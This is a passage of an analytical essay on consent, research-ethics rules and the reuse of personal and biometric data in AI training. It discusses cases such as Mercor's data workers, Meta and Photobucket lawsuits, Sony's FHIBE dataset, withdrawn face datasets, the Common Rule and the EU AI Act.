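The best reply to the argument is that people often permit things they cannot foresee. Someone who lends a friend a car does not know where the friend will drive, but she knows that the friend will bring it back and will not race or sell it. Her consent is valid because she understands these limits and they rule out what she would mind most.

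A participant could allow their data to be used in training for any research on speech, but forbid identification, voice cloning and transfer to other companies. US research rules allow a formal version of this, called broad consent, for future studies that researchers cannot yet describe.

Barocas and Nissenbaum explain why open-ended trust works fairly well in medicine. Patients rarely understand a treatment in detail, so they rely on the doctor's training, licensing, professional ethics and the law, which limit what the doctor may do before the patient signs anything. The consent form then has to cover only departures from what patients can already expect. AI developers don't belong to a comparable profession, so a consent form for AI training has to set more of those limits itself.

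Limits must also still apply when data or models change hands. Pistilli and Trevelin observe that one company may collect the consent, another may process the data and a third may adapt the model. The later companies often lack the original dataset, so they cannot find the people in it to ask for consent again. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has tried to secure limits through contracts with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. Actors can opt in or out and have some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin say it is unclear how far this protects them. The contracts bind the companies that signed them but do little to stop anyone else from cloning an actor's voice from a published audiobook.

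Pistilli and Trevelin raise two further objections to consent. One, which they call the temporality problem, is that a person can give consent in a moment but cannot take it back in the same way, because a trained model retains the influence of the data. Even if developers cannot remove that influence, the original consent can still be valid. People validly agree to other things they cannot undo, such as donating a kidney or giving an interview for publication. But they need to know beforehand when the decision becomes final. A form that promises withdrawal "at any time", without mentioning that a finished model will stay as it is, misleads people about something that may well matter to them.

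The other objection, the "autonomy trap", is that people who consent to training help build systems that later restrict their own choices. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of lending software that learns from financial histories and then sorts people by risk. This is the weakest of the three objections to consent. Many valid choices narrow later ones, including taking a job or signing a lease. The lending software would also score an applicant whose records had never been used in training, so refusing consent would not have protected her.

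Barocas and Nissenbaum raised a better objection to relying on consent, which they called the tyranny of the minority. Once enough people disclose a fact about themselves, software can infer the same fact about people who kept it private and never got to decide whether it should, as the relationship model trained on Meta's videos could do. Even perfect consent from every participant would therefore not settle whether anyone should build such a model.

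The argument from unforeseeable use therefore succeeds against a form that asks only for permission to "train AI models", but not against every form. A developer can obtain valid consent if it states the kinds of use people would object to, rules some of them out, and controls the data and the model well enough to keep its word.

### People who need the money

Valid consent requires a real choice as well as understanding. Developers increasingly pay people to supply recordings or skilled work, and some of those people badly need the income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees among those who do this work.

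Mercor, a large San Francisco supplier of training data, hires professionals to produce it for AI developers. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT. She followed an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour to a Mercor page with instructions to switch on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the page.

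Weeks later, still unemployed and looking for somewhere to live, she did the interview. The job offer required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She signed at once. Nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for, and managers referred only to "the client". She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Its next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting scheduled for 45 minutes after she was due to sign.

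Katya probably consented voluntarily on Faden and Beauchamp's account. They count a choice as involuntary when another person controls it, for example through threats or manipulation. Mercor did not cause her money troubles, and its offer of decent pay gave her an option she had lacked. Treating her consent as void because she was poor would also imply that poor people cannot validly accept jobs.

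Still, someone who needs to save for rent can't easily object to particular terms. Pistilli and Trevelin use the phrase "manufactured consent" for formal agreement by people who have no power to bargain. Under the GDPR's stricter standard, a company would have to ask whether Katya could refuse the monitoring and keep her job, which she apparently could not.

The clearer fault is that Katya was not told who the client was or what the work was for, so she could not judge whether she objected to either. More money would not have fixed that, and Mercor could have told her while giving up little except its client's secrecy. Her assignments, writing and rating chatbot answers, involved biometric data less directly than Meta's filmed conversations did, but the job began with her face and voice on camera.

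By late April 2026, a data breach at Mercor had led to at least seven proposed class actions, according to *USA*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Bindley, 2026). The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Plaintiffs also claim that Mercor used the recorded interviews to train AI models, and that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor said it would "strongly dispute the speculative claims". No court has found the allegations to be true.

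If Mercor did train a model on the interviews, it combined that purpose with assessing applicants. An applicant has to appear on camera to be considered for the work, but the company does not need to train on the recording to assess her. Mercor could have asked for permission to train in a separate question and still considered applicants who said no.

The breach also raises the issue of data security, which consent forms seldom dwell on. *Gill v. Mercor*, filed on 1 April 2026, alleges that the attack exposed data on more than 40,000 people, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, summarises a complaint that cites reports that the thieves took about three terabytes of video and identity checks, including interviews and government documents. An applicant who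 agrees to be recorded usually assumes that the company will keep the recording safe. If it cannot, she has consented under a mistaken belief about something more important than most of what the form told her.

Workers may also have agreed to limits on where they can bring disputes. ClaimsHero's *Mercor data breach claim*, a page that recruits claimants, states that Mercor's worker agreement requires disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court.

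### Consent through terms of service

Most people who supply voice recordings to a large company accept its terms of service when they open an account, rather than signing a contract for the purpose. Nicholas Robinson sued Meta under an anti-hacking law, alleging that it collected his voiceprint when he made a call on Messenger. On 15 September 2026, Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case because Robinson had consented to the alleged collection by accepting Meta's terms, as MediaPost reported in *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026).

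Anti-hacking laws generally punish people who take data without permission, so a company with broad permission has a good defence. BIPA, by contrast, requires a written notice and a release that specifically concern the biometric identifier. Natalie Delgado's BIPA case against Meta is therefore still going, as Kimery (2026) noted in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* after Breyer's ruling.

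Meta had also argued that its terms barred Delgado's claim under an Illinois statute because they provide that California law governs all disputes. Judge Susan Illston rejected the argument in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*. Courthouse News quoted her as writing that if California law applied, Illinois would suffer "a complete negation of its biometric privacy protections". Accepting a company's terms can therefore count as consent under one law but not another.

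Other California rulings from 2026 show limits to consent by terms. In April, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that people agree to Meta's privacy policy by continuing to use its services, and dismissed a suit over data from food banks' websites. But she allowed that the plaintiffs might not have consented to sharing medical and financial data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026). In May, Judge Rita Lin let claims proceed over an alleged scheme to collect Android users' browsing information through channels meant for calls. She found it plausible that users had not agreed to this and would not have, as MLex reported in *Meta, Google must face US privacy claims over app-to-app communications, judge rules* (2026). In June, another federal judge rejected consent as a ground for dismissing claims about health information against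 an online pharmacy, according to Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026). Biometric data is about as sensitive as health data, so a company would be unwise to treat Breyer's ruling as a general licence. That ruling concerned the collection of a voiceprint and leaves open whether the same terms would permit training a voice-cloning model.

Morally, acceptance of terms is weak evidence of authorisation, because hardly anyone reads them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018). They asked 543 university students to join an invented social network whose terms included handing over a first-born child as payment. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed the clause about the child. The students risked nothing real, but few people read more carefully when they join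 a real service. On O'Neill's account, a user who has never seen a description of voiceprint collection has not agreed to it, whatever a court may decide. Silence is even weaker evidence, but the photo-storage company Photobucket allegedly treated it as consent to AI training.

### A dataset built around consent

Sony AI set out to show that developers can do better. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Alice Xiang, Jerone Andrews and colleagues presented the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers use it to test whether systems that detect faces, match faces or describe people work equally well for different groups.

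Sony's data suppliers recruited adults to submit photographs of themselves. The consent form explained what the dataset was for, that others could download it, and what data Sony would collect, including sensitive facts such as ancestry. Participants described their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so no annotator had to guess these from their looks. Sony required that participants be paid at least the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the payment, and Sony then removes their images from the dataset. The researchers used software to paint over bystanders who had not agreed to appear.

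The argument from unforeseeable use largely doesn't apply to FHIBE because its purpose is narrow. Sony's terms let users check models for bias and work on reducing it, but bar them from using the images to train models for other purposes. A participant can understand that purpose without knowing which models people will test. Withdrawal is also simpler than with training data, since testing a model on a photograph leaves nothing of the photograph in the model. Copies that other researchers have already downloaded remain a problem, and Sony depends on those researchers to respect its terms.

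Because of the same narrowness, FHIBE shows only that a company can obtain careful consent for testing, which needs far fewer images than training does. The scraped collection DataComp CommonPool has over a million times as many images as FHIBE. Meta's conversation dataset is better evidence about training, since its participants signed consent forms, but Emilia2 contains over 50 times as many hours of scraped audio. A developer who insists on individual consent may have to accept a smaller dataset, pay much more, or use the consented recordings only for the parts of training where they matter most.

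Paying people for photographs may encourage them to submit pictures of someone else. Some of the photographs submitted for FHIBE appeared to come from the internet, so the person who signed the consent form might not have been the person in the picture. The researchers excluded suspicious images. A form is of no use if the wrong person signed it, so a developer has to check identities, which may require collecting still more biometric data.

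### What the public and AI practitioners think

Surveys can show whether developers share the expectations of the people whose data they use, though they cannot settle what makes consent valid. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports survey responses collected in 2025 from 212 members of the public and 76 AI academics and industry professionals. One question was whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent.

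| Group | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 4% |
| Practitioners | 64% | 31% |

Most practitioners agreed with the public, but practitioners were nearly eight times as likely as the public to favour training without consent. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find it burdensome to track down rights holders, and that many practitioners have well-paid jobs that benefit from faster development.

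The exact percentages deserve little weight. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey exchange site, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents lived in Europe. The question also concerned copyright, which protects the person who took a photograph and usually gives no rights to the person in it. Someone could object to unpaid use of an artist's work but not to the scraping of faces, or the reverse.

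In an older survey, which Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* in 2020, the journal asked 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI about faces directly. About 40% thought researchers should get informed consent before putting people's faces in a recognition dataset, and more than half thought this unnecessary. Opinion may have shifted since, and the two surveys asked different questions of different people. But the researchers in 2020 had a reason to find consent unnecessary, because many of their colleagues relied on the practice they were judging.

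## Research ethics rules and the collections they miss

Scientists who study people often need a committee's approval as well as the participants' consent. This requirement grew out of abuses in medicine, where researchers usually meet the people they study. AI developers may never meet the people whose faces or voices they use, and the rules don't cover many of their projects.

### The founding codes

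In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its judgment included ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code. Under the first, voluntary consent is "absolutely essential" and each experimenter is personally responsible for the quality of that consent.

The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as guidance for doctors, and in 1975 it added the duty to submit a study to an independent committee. The latest revision, from October 2024, requires researchers to get consent to the collection, storage and foreseeable secondary use of data that could identify someone. A committee must approve any database meant for multiple purposes and monitor its use. If asking for consent is impracticable, researchers may reuse stored data only with a committee's approval. The Declaration is not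 itself a law, and it concerns medical research, so it would apply to a model that screens voices for depression but not to one that animates an avatar.

The US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, for 40 years. It did not tell them their diagnosis or treat them, even after penicillin became available. The press exposed the study in 1972, and Congress set up a commission that published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report bases consent on respect for persons and requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits. Under its duty of justice, researchers should not pick people because they are poor or easy to recruit. Federal agencies built the Common Rule on these principles in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common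 Rule)* (2026).

### The questions in the Common Rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the wording in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A researcher can read it as a series of questions:

1. Does a federal agency conduct, support or regulate the project? If not, the Rule does not apply.
2. Is it research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge"? Journalism and criminal investigations do not count.
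3. Does it concern living individuals?
4. Does the researcher interact with those people, or use identifiable private information about them?
5. Does an exemption apply?
6. If none does, has an institutional review board (IRB) approved the project, and have the people consented or the board waived consent?
7. If the researcher wants to keep the data for later studies, is broad consent available?

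Information is private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record, or if it concerns behaviour in a place where they can reasonably expect that nobody is recording. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily find out whose it is. Whether information is identifiable can therefore depend on who holds it, as under BIPA's capability test. If a hospital removes the names from its EEG recordings before sending them to a model developer, and the developer cannot easily recover the names, the developer's work falls outside the Rule.

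Some developers argue that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm is not research, because it produces a tool rather than knowledge. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advised the US health secretary, accepted this argument only for an algorithm that nobody will use beyond the original dataset. It compared a tool intended for other people to a new diagnostic test, which developers must also try on some people before using it on others.

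### Three projects

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant asks volunteers to do mental arithmetic while a researcher criticises their answers. A chest strap records their heart rates, and the laboratory trains a model to detect stress. The researcher interacts with the volunteers, so they are human subjects even if nobody writes down their names.

The Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand. But the exemption covers only information collected through people's answers or by audiovisual recording, which leaves out heart sensor data. It also excludes tasks that the researcher has reason to think people will find embarrassing. An IRB therefore has to review the study. A single member may be able to approve it if it poses only minimal risk, which the Rule defines as no greater than the risk of daily life or a routine examination.

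Volunteers must receive the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding, including the foreseeable risks and their right to stop. The form must also say either that the laboratory may reuse their data without asking again once it has removed identifiers, or that it will never reuse the data. The first statement suits a heart-rate file better than a video, since removing a name from a video leaves the face. SACHRP thought the form should explicitly warn people that someone might still identify them later.

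Suppose the same university scrapes a million photographs of faces from public websites. The researchers don't interact with anyone, so the Rule applies only if they use identifiable private information. The definition covers information "about" a person, and SACHRP advised against reading it so narrowly that it excludes pictures used to learn about faces in general. However, people who post pictures publicly can hardly expect them to stay out of public view, so the pictures may not count as private. Even if they do, the Rule exempts secondary research on information that is "publicly available", a term it does not define. Either way, the university doesn't need the committee's approval or anyone's consent.

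SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved. It also expected that if an IRB did review such a project, it would probably waive consent. An IRB can do so only if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. The second condition becomes weaker as more people are affected, because a researcher with a million photographs can easily show that asking everyone is impracticable.

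A company that pays for its own collection could repeat the stress experiment, with the same chest straps and the same critical researcher, and the Common Rule would not require an ethics committee to review it. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical studies of the medical products it regulates, which would matter if the company were developing a medical device. State laws such as BIPA still apply.

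Universities can end up working with data that a company collected this way. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread between them. Cornell University's review programme decided it did not need to review the Cornell researchers' part, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal *PNAS* published the results in 2014 and added a note of concern that users might not have been able to opt out, though it accepted that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook.

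### What broad consent allows

Laboratories often want to keep recordings for studies not yet designed. Since 2019 the Common Rule has let them ask for broad consent to storage and later research, instead of consent to each study. Hospitals can ask for the same consent to use patients' records, because it can also cover data collected for purposes other than research.

The form must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. It must state what data researchers may use, whether they may share it, what kinds of institutions may receive it and how long they may keep it, which can be indefinitely. If people won't be told about each study, the form must state this, and also that they might have refused some of the studies. Later, an IRB checks whether each proposed study fits the description.

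This is close to consent that is open-ended within limits, which can answer the objection that people cannot consent to uses they cannot foresee. A form that permits "research on speech disorders" would not cover a voice-cloning product, but one that permits "AI research" might cover almost anything, and its validity would depend on what a reasonable person takes the phrase to include.

The Rule also bars an IRB from waiving consent for the storage or secondary research use of a person's identifiable data if that person has refused broad consent. This protects people who refuse, but it also gives institutions a reason not to ask, because asking means keeping track of every refusal, and they can still apply for a waiver if they never ask.

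### Face datasets after their withdrawal

In the mid-2010s, researchers assembled three of the best-known datasets of faces and people without asking the people in them. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey found that the "celebrities" in one of these datasets, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, included journalists and academics, some of them critics of surveillance.

For the DukeMTMC dataset, eight cameras on Duke University's campus recorded more than 2,700 people in 2014. An institutional review board had approved the study, but the researchers did not follow the approved plan. They filmed outdoors instead of indoors and published the footage without the agreed restrictions on access, as the student newspaper *The Chronicle* reported in 2019.

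The University of Washington's MegaFace included a training set of 4.7 million photographs of 672,000 people, taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Most of the photographs had Creative Commons licences, but most did not permit commercial use (*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, 2026). The photographers granted the licences, not the people pictured.

Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M from its website in June 2019, saying "the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*. The same year, a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned subset of the dataset as training data for a competition. Duke also withdrew its dataset in 2019, and *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) lists MegaFace's training set as no longer available from its official website.

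Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or the older Labeled Faces in the Wild. According to the summary in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), they found that the withdrawn datasets remained widely available through file-sharing sites and in derivative datasets. Narayanan wrote in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* that they counted at least 20 derivatives of Labeled Faces in the Wild alone. During the pandemic, researchers added masks to withdrawn face images to improve recognition of masked people, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

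The evidence from public code is more mixed. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. A new search in December 2022 found only four. Use may have declined, but the new search relied on Google and could not cover private code, and the two counts may have used different methods.

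Experiments in *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026), published in November, still used MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. The paper also describes other collections that developers built from MS-Celeb-1M or its list of names.

| Dataset | People | Images | Connection to MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 10 million | Original |
| MS1MV2 | 85,000 | 5.8 million | Cleaned version |
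| MS1MV3 | 93,431 | 5.2 million | Cleaned version |
| Glint360K | 360,000 | 17 million | Extends MS1MV2 |
| WebFace42M | 2.06 million | 42.5 million | List of names partly taken from it |

Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M for the people in MS1MV3 by comparing face embeddings, and flagged 88.6% of them, or about 83,000 people. Some of these matches may be wrong, because reviewers who checked 100 matches from a different dataset by eye confirmed about 69%. Still, the shared names make a large overlap likely. Deleting a dataset does not stop other developers from using its list of names to scrape photos of the same people again.

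Researchers also kept using MegaFace after its withdrawal. *UniTSFace* (2023) reports tests on more than a million of its images, *LAFS* (2024) tests its model on the dataset, and a November 2026 survey of face verification still describes it as publicly available. For *LAFS*, researchers also collected 1.2 million new Flickr images by searching for tags that included "baby", so this kind of scraping continued long after the scandals.

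*Multimodal datasets* questions whether withdrawal is the right remedy, arguing that outside researchers need access to large collections to find their faults. It favours stricter licences over deletion. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a copy under controlled access, but a much weaker one for an open download, since a licence works only if people follow it.

### What publishers ask for now

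Publication rules have become stricter since 2019, but they don't restrain companies that don't want to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires researchers to state in a checklist whether they told participants about risks and obtained approval from an IRB or its local equivalent. The checklist also covers participants' instructions and pay, and safeguards for risky releases such as scraped datasets. Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. Medical journals generally require authors to name the committee that approved a study and to state that participants consented.

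*BEACON* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) includes a completed NeurIPS checklist for a dataset of people playing Valorant, a competitive shooting game. The researchers recorded about 102 hours of mouse movements, keystrokes, network traffic and screen video from 28 players, mostly in a university laboratory in Patiala, India. They wanted to help software recognise people by how they play.

Players gave written consent before every session, and the researchers told them which signals they would capture. The researchers also warned players that the screen recording might catch private notifications, and discarded sessions on request. Players can later ask for all their sessions to be removed, so the researchers keep a private table that links each player's name to a code such as P001.

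Singh and colleagues call their published data "fully anonymized", but it is better described as pseudonymous, meaning that codes have replaced the names. Their best model picked the right player 70.8% of the time from one minute of mouse and keyboard data. Random guessing among 28 people would succeed 3.6% of the time, though that baseline is somewhat too low because one player supplied 19 of the 79 sessions and a model could gain by guessing the most frequent players. Even so, someone with another labelled recording of a player might be able to recognise that person in the dataset.

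The checklist is also a limited check on consent. Singh and colleagues answered yes to the question about ethics approval and cited their institute's ethical guidelines, but gave no approval number. They did not publish the consent form, so readers cannot tell how clearly players agreed to a public release. The licence bars commercial use, and the researchers discourage covert profiling and the monitoring of workers without their consent. As with FHIBE, they cannot recall downloaded copies. BEACON is a student project and cannot represent the whole field, though its consent process is much more careful than those behind the withdrawn face datasets.

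### Research and testing under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts work according to its purpose and stage, not its funding. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which helps companies as much as universities. The GDPR still applies to any personal data used in exempt work.

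The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets rules for such tests of high-risk systems, which include many that identify people, sort them by biometric traits or recognise their emotions. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority. According to the European Commission's published answers about the Act, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to another six, and the authority may inspect it without notice. Any effects on the people tested must be reversible, or the developer must be able to disregard the results.

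Article 61 requires those people's informed consent before they take part. The developer must explain the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how they can ask it to reverse or ignore the system's output. It must date and document the consent and give them a copy. People who leave can demand that the developer delete their personal data. Article 60 makes an exception for police testing where asking for consent would prevent the test.

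These protections cover the people on whom a developer tests a system, but not the people whose data trained it. Suppose a company trains an emotion recognition system on podcasts and then tests it on callers to a customer helpline. Article 61 requires the callers' consent but not that of the podcasters, who would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Should companies face ethics review?

US officials have given little recent guidance on this. The government terminated HHS's SACHRP committee in March 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee* page. The committee's 2022 recommendations had never been official policy. In June 2026 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, issued advice on AI, but it covers the honest use of AI tools in applications and research, according to UMaine's *New NIH Guidance on Use of AI* (2026). In April 2026 the Congressional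 Research Service suggested that policymakers consider whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers reuse their identifiable data to develop AI, and whether it should apply to such work.

Some universities give more practical advice. UCCS's *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026) advises researchers who transcribe interviews with AI to tell participants whether the recordings will train future models.

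The case for extending review to companies starts from the fact that a study's risk depends little on who funds it. A heart-rate recording reveals the same things about a volunteer whether a federal grant or an investor paid for the sensor, and companies often collect far more data than universities do. None of the Belmont principles depends on the source of funding. SACHRP observed that the current rules let regulators avoid asking whether federally funded research should meet a higher standard than commercial activity.

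Critics answer that review delays useful work and prevents little harm, as the law professor Carl Schneider argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) partly agree, writing that IRBs struggle to keep pace with AI in healthcare, which causes delays and gaps in risk assessment. They propose matching the amount of review to a project's maturity and its possible effect on people.

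Another objection is that committees protect institutions more than participants, because the institution that wants the research usually runs the committee and would suffer from a scandal. The Common Rule offers only a modest defence. It bars IRB members from voting on projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but only one of the five or more members has to come from outside the institution. A company that chose and paid its own board would have at least as strong an incentive to favour itself.

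Applying the existing Common Rule to companies would change less than its supporters might hope. Scraped photographs would remain exempt because they are publicly available, and an IRB could still waive consent for many other collections. IRBs may count the value of the knowledge research produces, but under the rule they should not consider the "possible long-range effects" of applying it. An IRB could therefore weigh the risk that a participant's recording leaks, but probably not the risk that employers use the finished model to monitor other people. SACHRP objected that this counts benefits to society but not harms to it. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* reports that some researchers and bioethicists think the limit unnecessarily restricts IRBs' moral responsibilities. The limit does have a purpose, because without it an IRB could block almost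 any research it disliked by speculating about distant effects.

A narrower reform would be easier to defend. Lawmakers could require outside review only when a public or private organisation collects biometric data to identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. A deadline like the AI Act's 30 days would limit delay, but approving plans by default would be a weak safeguard if reviewers had too little time to read them. To address the worry about self-protection, organisations could publish their consent forms, as the Common Rule already requires for federally supported clinical trials. Outsiders could then compare what participants agreed to with what the organisation later did with their data.

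## Reusing data collected for another purpose

Many organisations that want to train a model already hold suitable recordings, which people gave them for some other reason. Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and purpose limitation is the principle that restricts it. A committee advising the US health department proposed an early version of this principle in *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), recommending that people be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.

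The GDPR requires an organisation to specify its purposes when it collects personal data, but allows it to use the data later for other purposes that are compatible with the original ones. To judge compatibility, the organisation must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which people supplied the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Scientific research counts as compatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards.

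The more vaguely a purpose is described, the less purpose limitation restricts reuse. If a company may collect photographs for "improving our products", almost any AI training fits that purpose. The EU data protection regulators' *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* gives "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague.

Secondary use differs from a data breach, which is a failure of security. Plaintiffs claim that thieves took recorded job interviews from Mercor, which would be a breach, and that Mercor itself trained models on the interviews, which would be a secondary use that better security would not have prevented. Sharing data is not secondary use if the purpose stays the same. When a hospital sends an EEG recording to an outside neurologist for an opinion, the purpose is still the patient's care.

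### The argument from publication

Developers who train on scraped recordings can defend the practice with a simple argument:

1. The person published the recording.
2. By publishing it, they permitted anyone to observe it.
3. Training a model on a recording is a way of observing it.
4. Anyone may therefore train on it.

Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to build a face search engine, has defended itself on similar grounds.

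Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), is a useful test of this argument because it rejects a simple division between private and public information. On her account, information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. She describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and terms of transmission. A patient may tell his doctor in confidence that he drinks too much. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the doctor has violated the norms of medicine.

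Many people in scraped photographs never published them. A friend, a parent or a wedding photographer did, so the argument that publishing a photograph implies consent to its reuse fails for anyone who did not agree to the upload.

People who publish their own recordings permit some kinds of observation, but not every use that observation makes possible. Someone who makes a phone call on a crowded train lets the other passengers hear her without agreeing to let them clone her voice. A person who posted holiday pictures on a public page in 2006 could expect strangers to look at them, but had no reason to expect a company to measure her face.

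Training also goes beyond observation, because a developer copies the recording, often computes embeddings from it, and uses the result to build a product that can run on millions of devices. In Nissenbaum's terms, this may change the type of information as well as its recipient, because a picture of a face becomes a set of measurements. BIPA makes a similar distinction by excluding photographs but covering scans of face geometry.

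A developer can argue that training doesn't single anyone out, because each photograph changes a model's weights only slightly and the model learns a general ability, such as finding the edge of a face. This argument is convincing for some models. For example, a transcription system trained on thousands of published lectures learns how English sounds, and a lecturer who put her own talk online has little reason to object if the system can neither recognise nor imitate her.

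The argument that reusing data for training does not affect the individuals in it is less convincing for face recognition. Developers usually train a recognition model on photographs grouped by person, so they have to tell individuals apart even if the finished model contains no names. In *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, a recognition system searching for people among a million other faces correctly identified 79.7% of those who appeared in its training data and 75.7% of those who did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that inclusion can make a person slightly easier to recognise.

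People may also object to helping build a tool even if it never singles them out. The MS-Celeb-1M dataset included critics of surveillance, whose faces helped train the technology they opposed. They objected to the technology's purpose, so their objection applies however little each person's data contributed.

A weakness of contextual integrity is that online norms are much less settled than medical ones. A company could even change them by ignoring them until people come to expect it. Nissenbaum therefore favors established norms by default but does not treat them as final. Someone who wants to change how information flows has to show that the change better serves the aims and values of the setting. Under that test, publication permits some training, but a developer who makes templates of people's faces needs a better justification than that their pictures were online.

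### Photobucket's dormant accounts

Photobucket, a photo-hosting company founded in 2003, allegedly had over 100 million users and 13 billion images at its peak. Most users left after it raised its prices in 2017, but the company kept their photos, according to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*.

In July 2024 Photobucket emailed users about new terms that would take effect a week later. Its *Important Updates to Terms of Use, Privacy* (2024) told them that continuing to use its services, "such as having us store your uploaded content", would count as consent. The terms let Photobucket license or sell public photographs to other companies, which could extract measurements of people's features to train AI. Users had 45 days to opt out before any sale. If they did, Photobucket would delete their accounts and all their photographs. They could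 also opt out later, but only from future sales.

Under Photobucket's new terms, someone who had forgotten the account and never opened the email agreed by doing nothing, as the company's own notice shows. Two further allegations come only from a lawsuit that the Chicago artist Mac Pierce and three other plaintiffs filed in December 2024. The plaintiffs say that links for deleting an account led to a page for accepting the new terms. They also say that Photobucket told a user in Illinois that it might already have sold his biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data*.

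Photobucket (2025) replied in a court filing that it had not licensed any images for biometric analysis or AI image generation and did not intend to. It said the plaintiffs' revised complaint conceded that no such licence existed yet. It also argued that BIPA excludes photographs, so a company that only stores or licenses them collects no biometric identifier. This is a strong argument on the wording of the Act, since the buyer, not the seller, would scan the faces. But it means BIPA may not apply when a company decides to sell a photo album as training data.

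In March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer ruled that the 2024 terms did not bind Pierce, whose last login was in 2014, because merely leaving photographs on the site was not "continued use". He reached the same conclusion about Valerie Cumming, who had not used the site since 2013 at the latest. But he held that the terms did bind Niki Hughes, who had last logged in no later than 2011, because she had accepted the 2006 terms, which advised users to check the site for changes, and had not opted out. He sent some of her claims to arbitration and paused the rest of the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) reported.

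The post on Eric Goldman's blog criticises the different treatment of Pierce and Hughes, because Pierce's terms had also told him to review them regularly. The criticism seems fair. Hardly anyone rereads the terms of a website they abandoned 13 years earlier, and although Hughes admitted receiving the emails, she had paid no attention to them.

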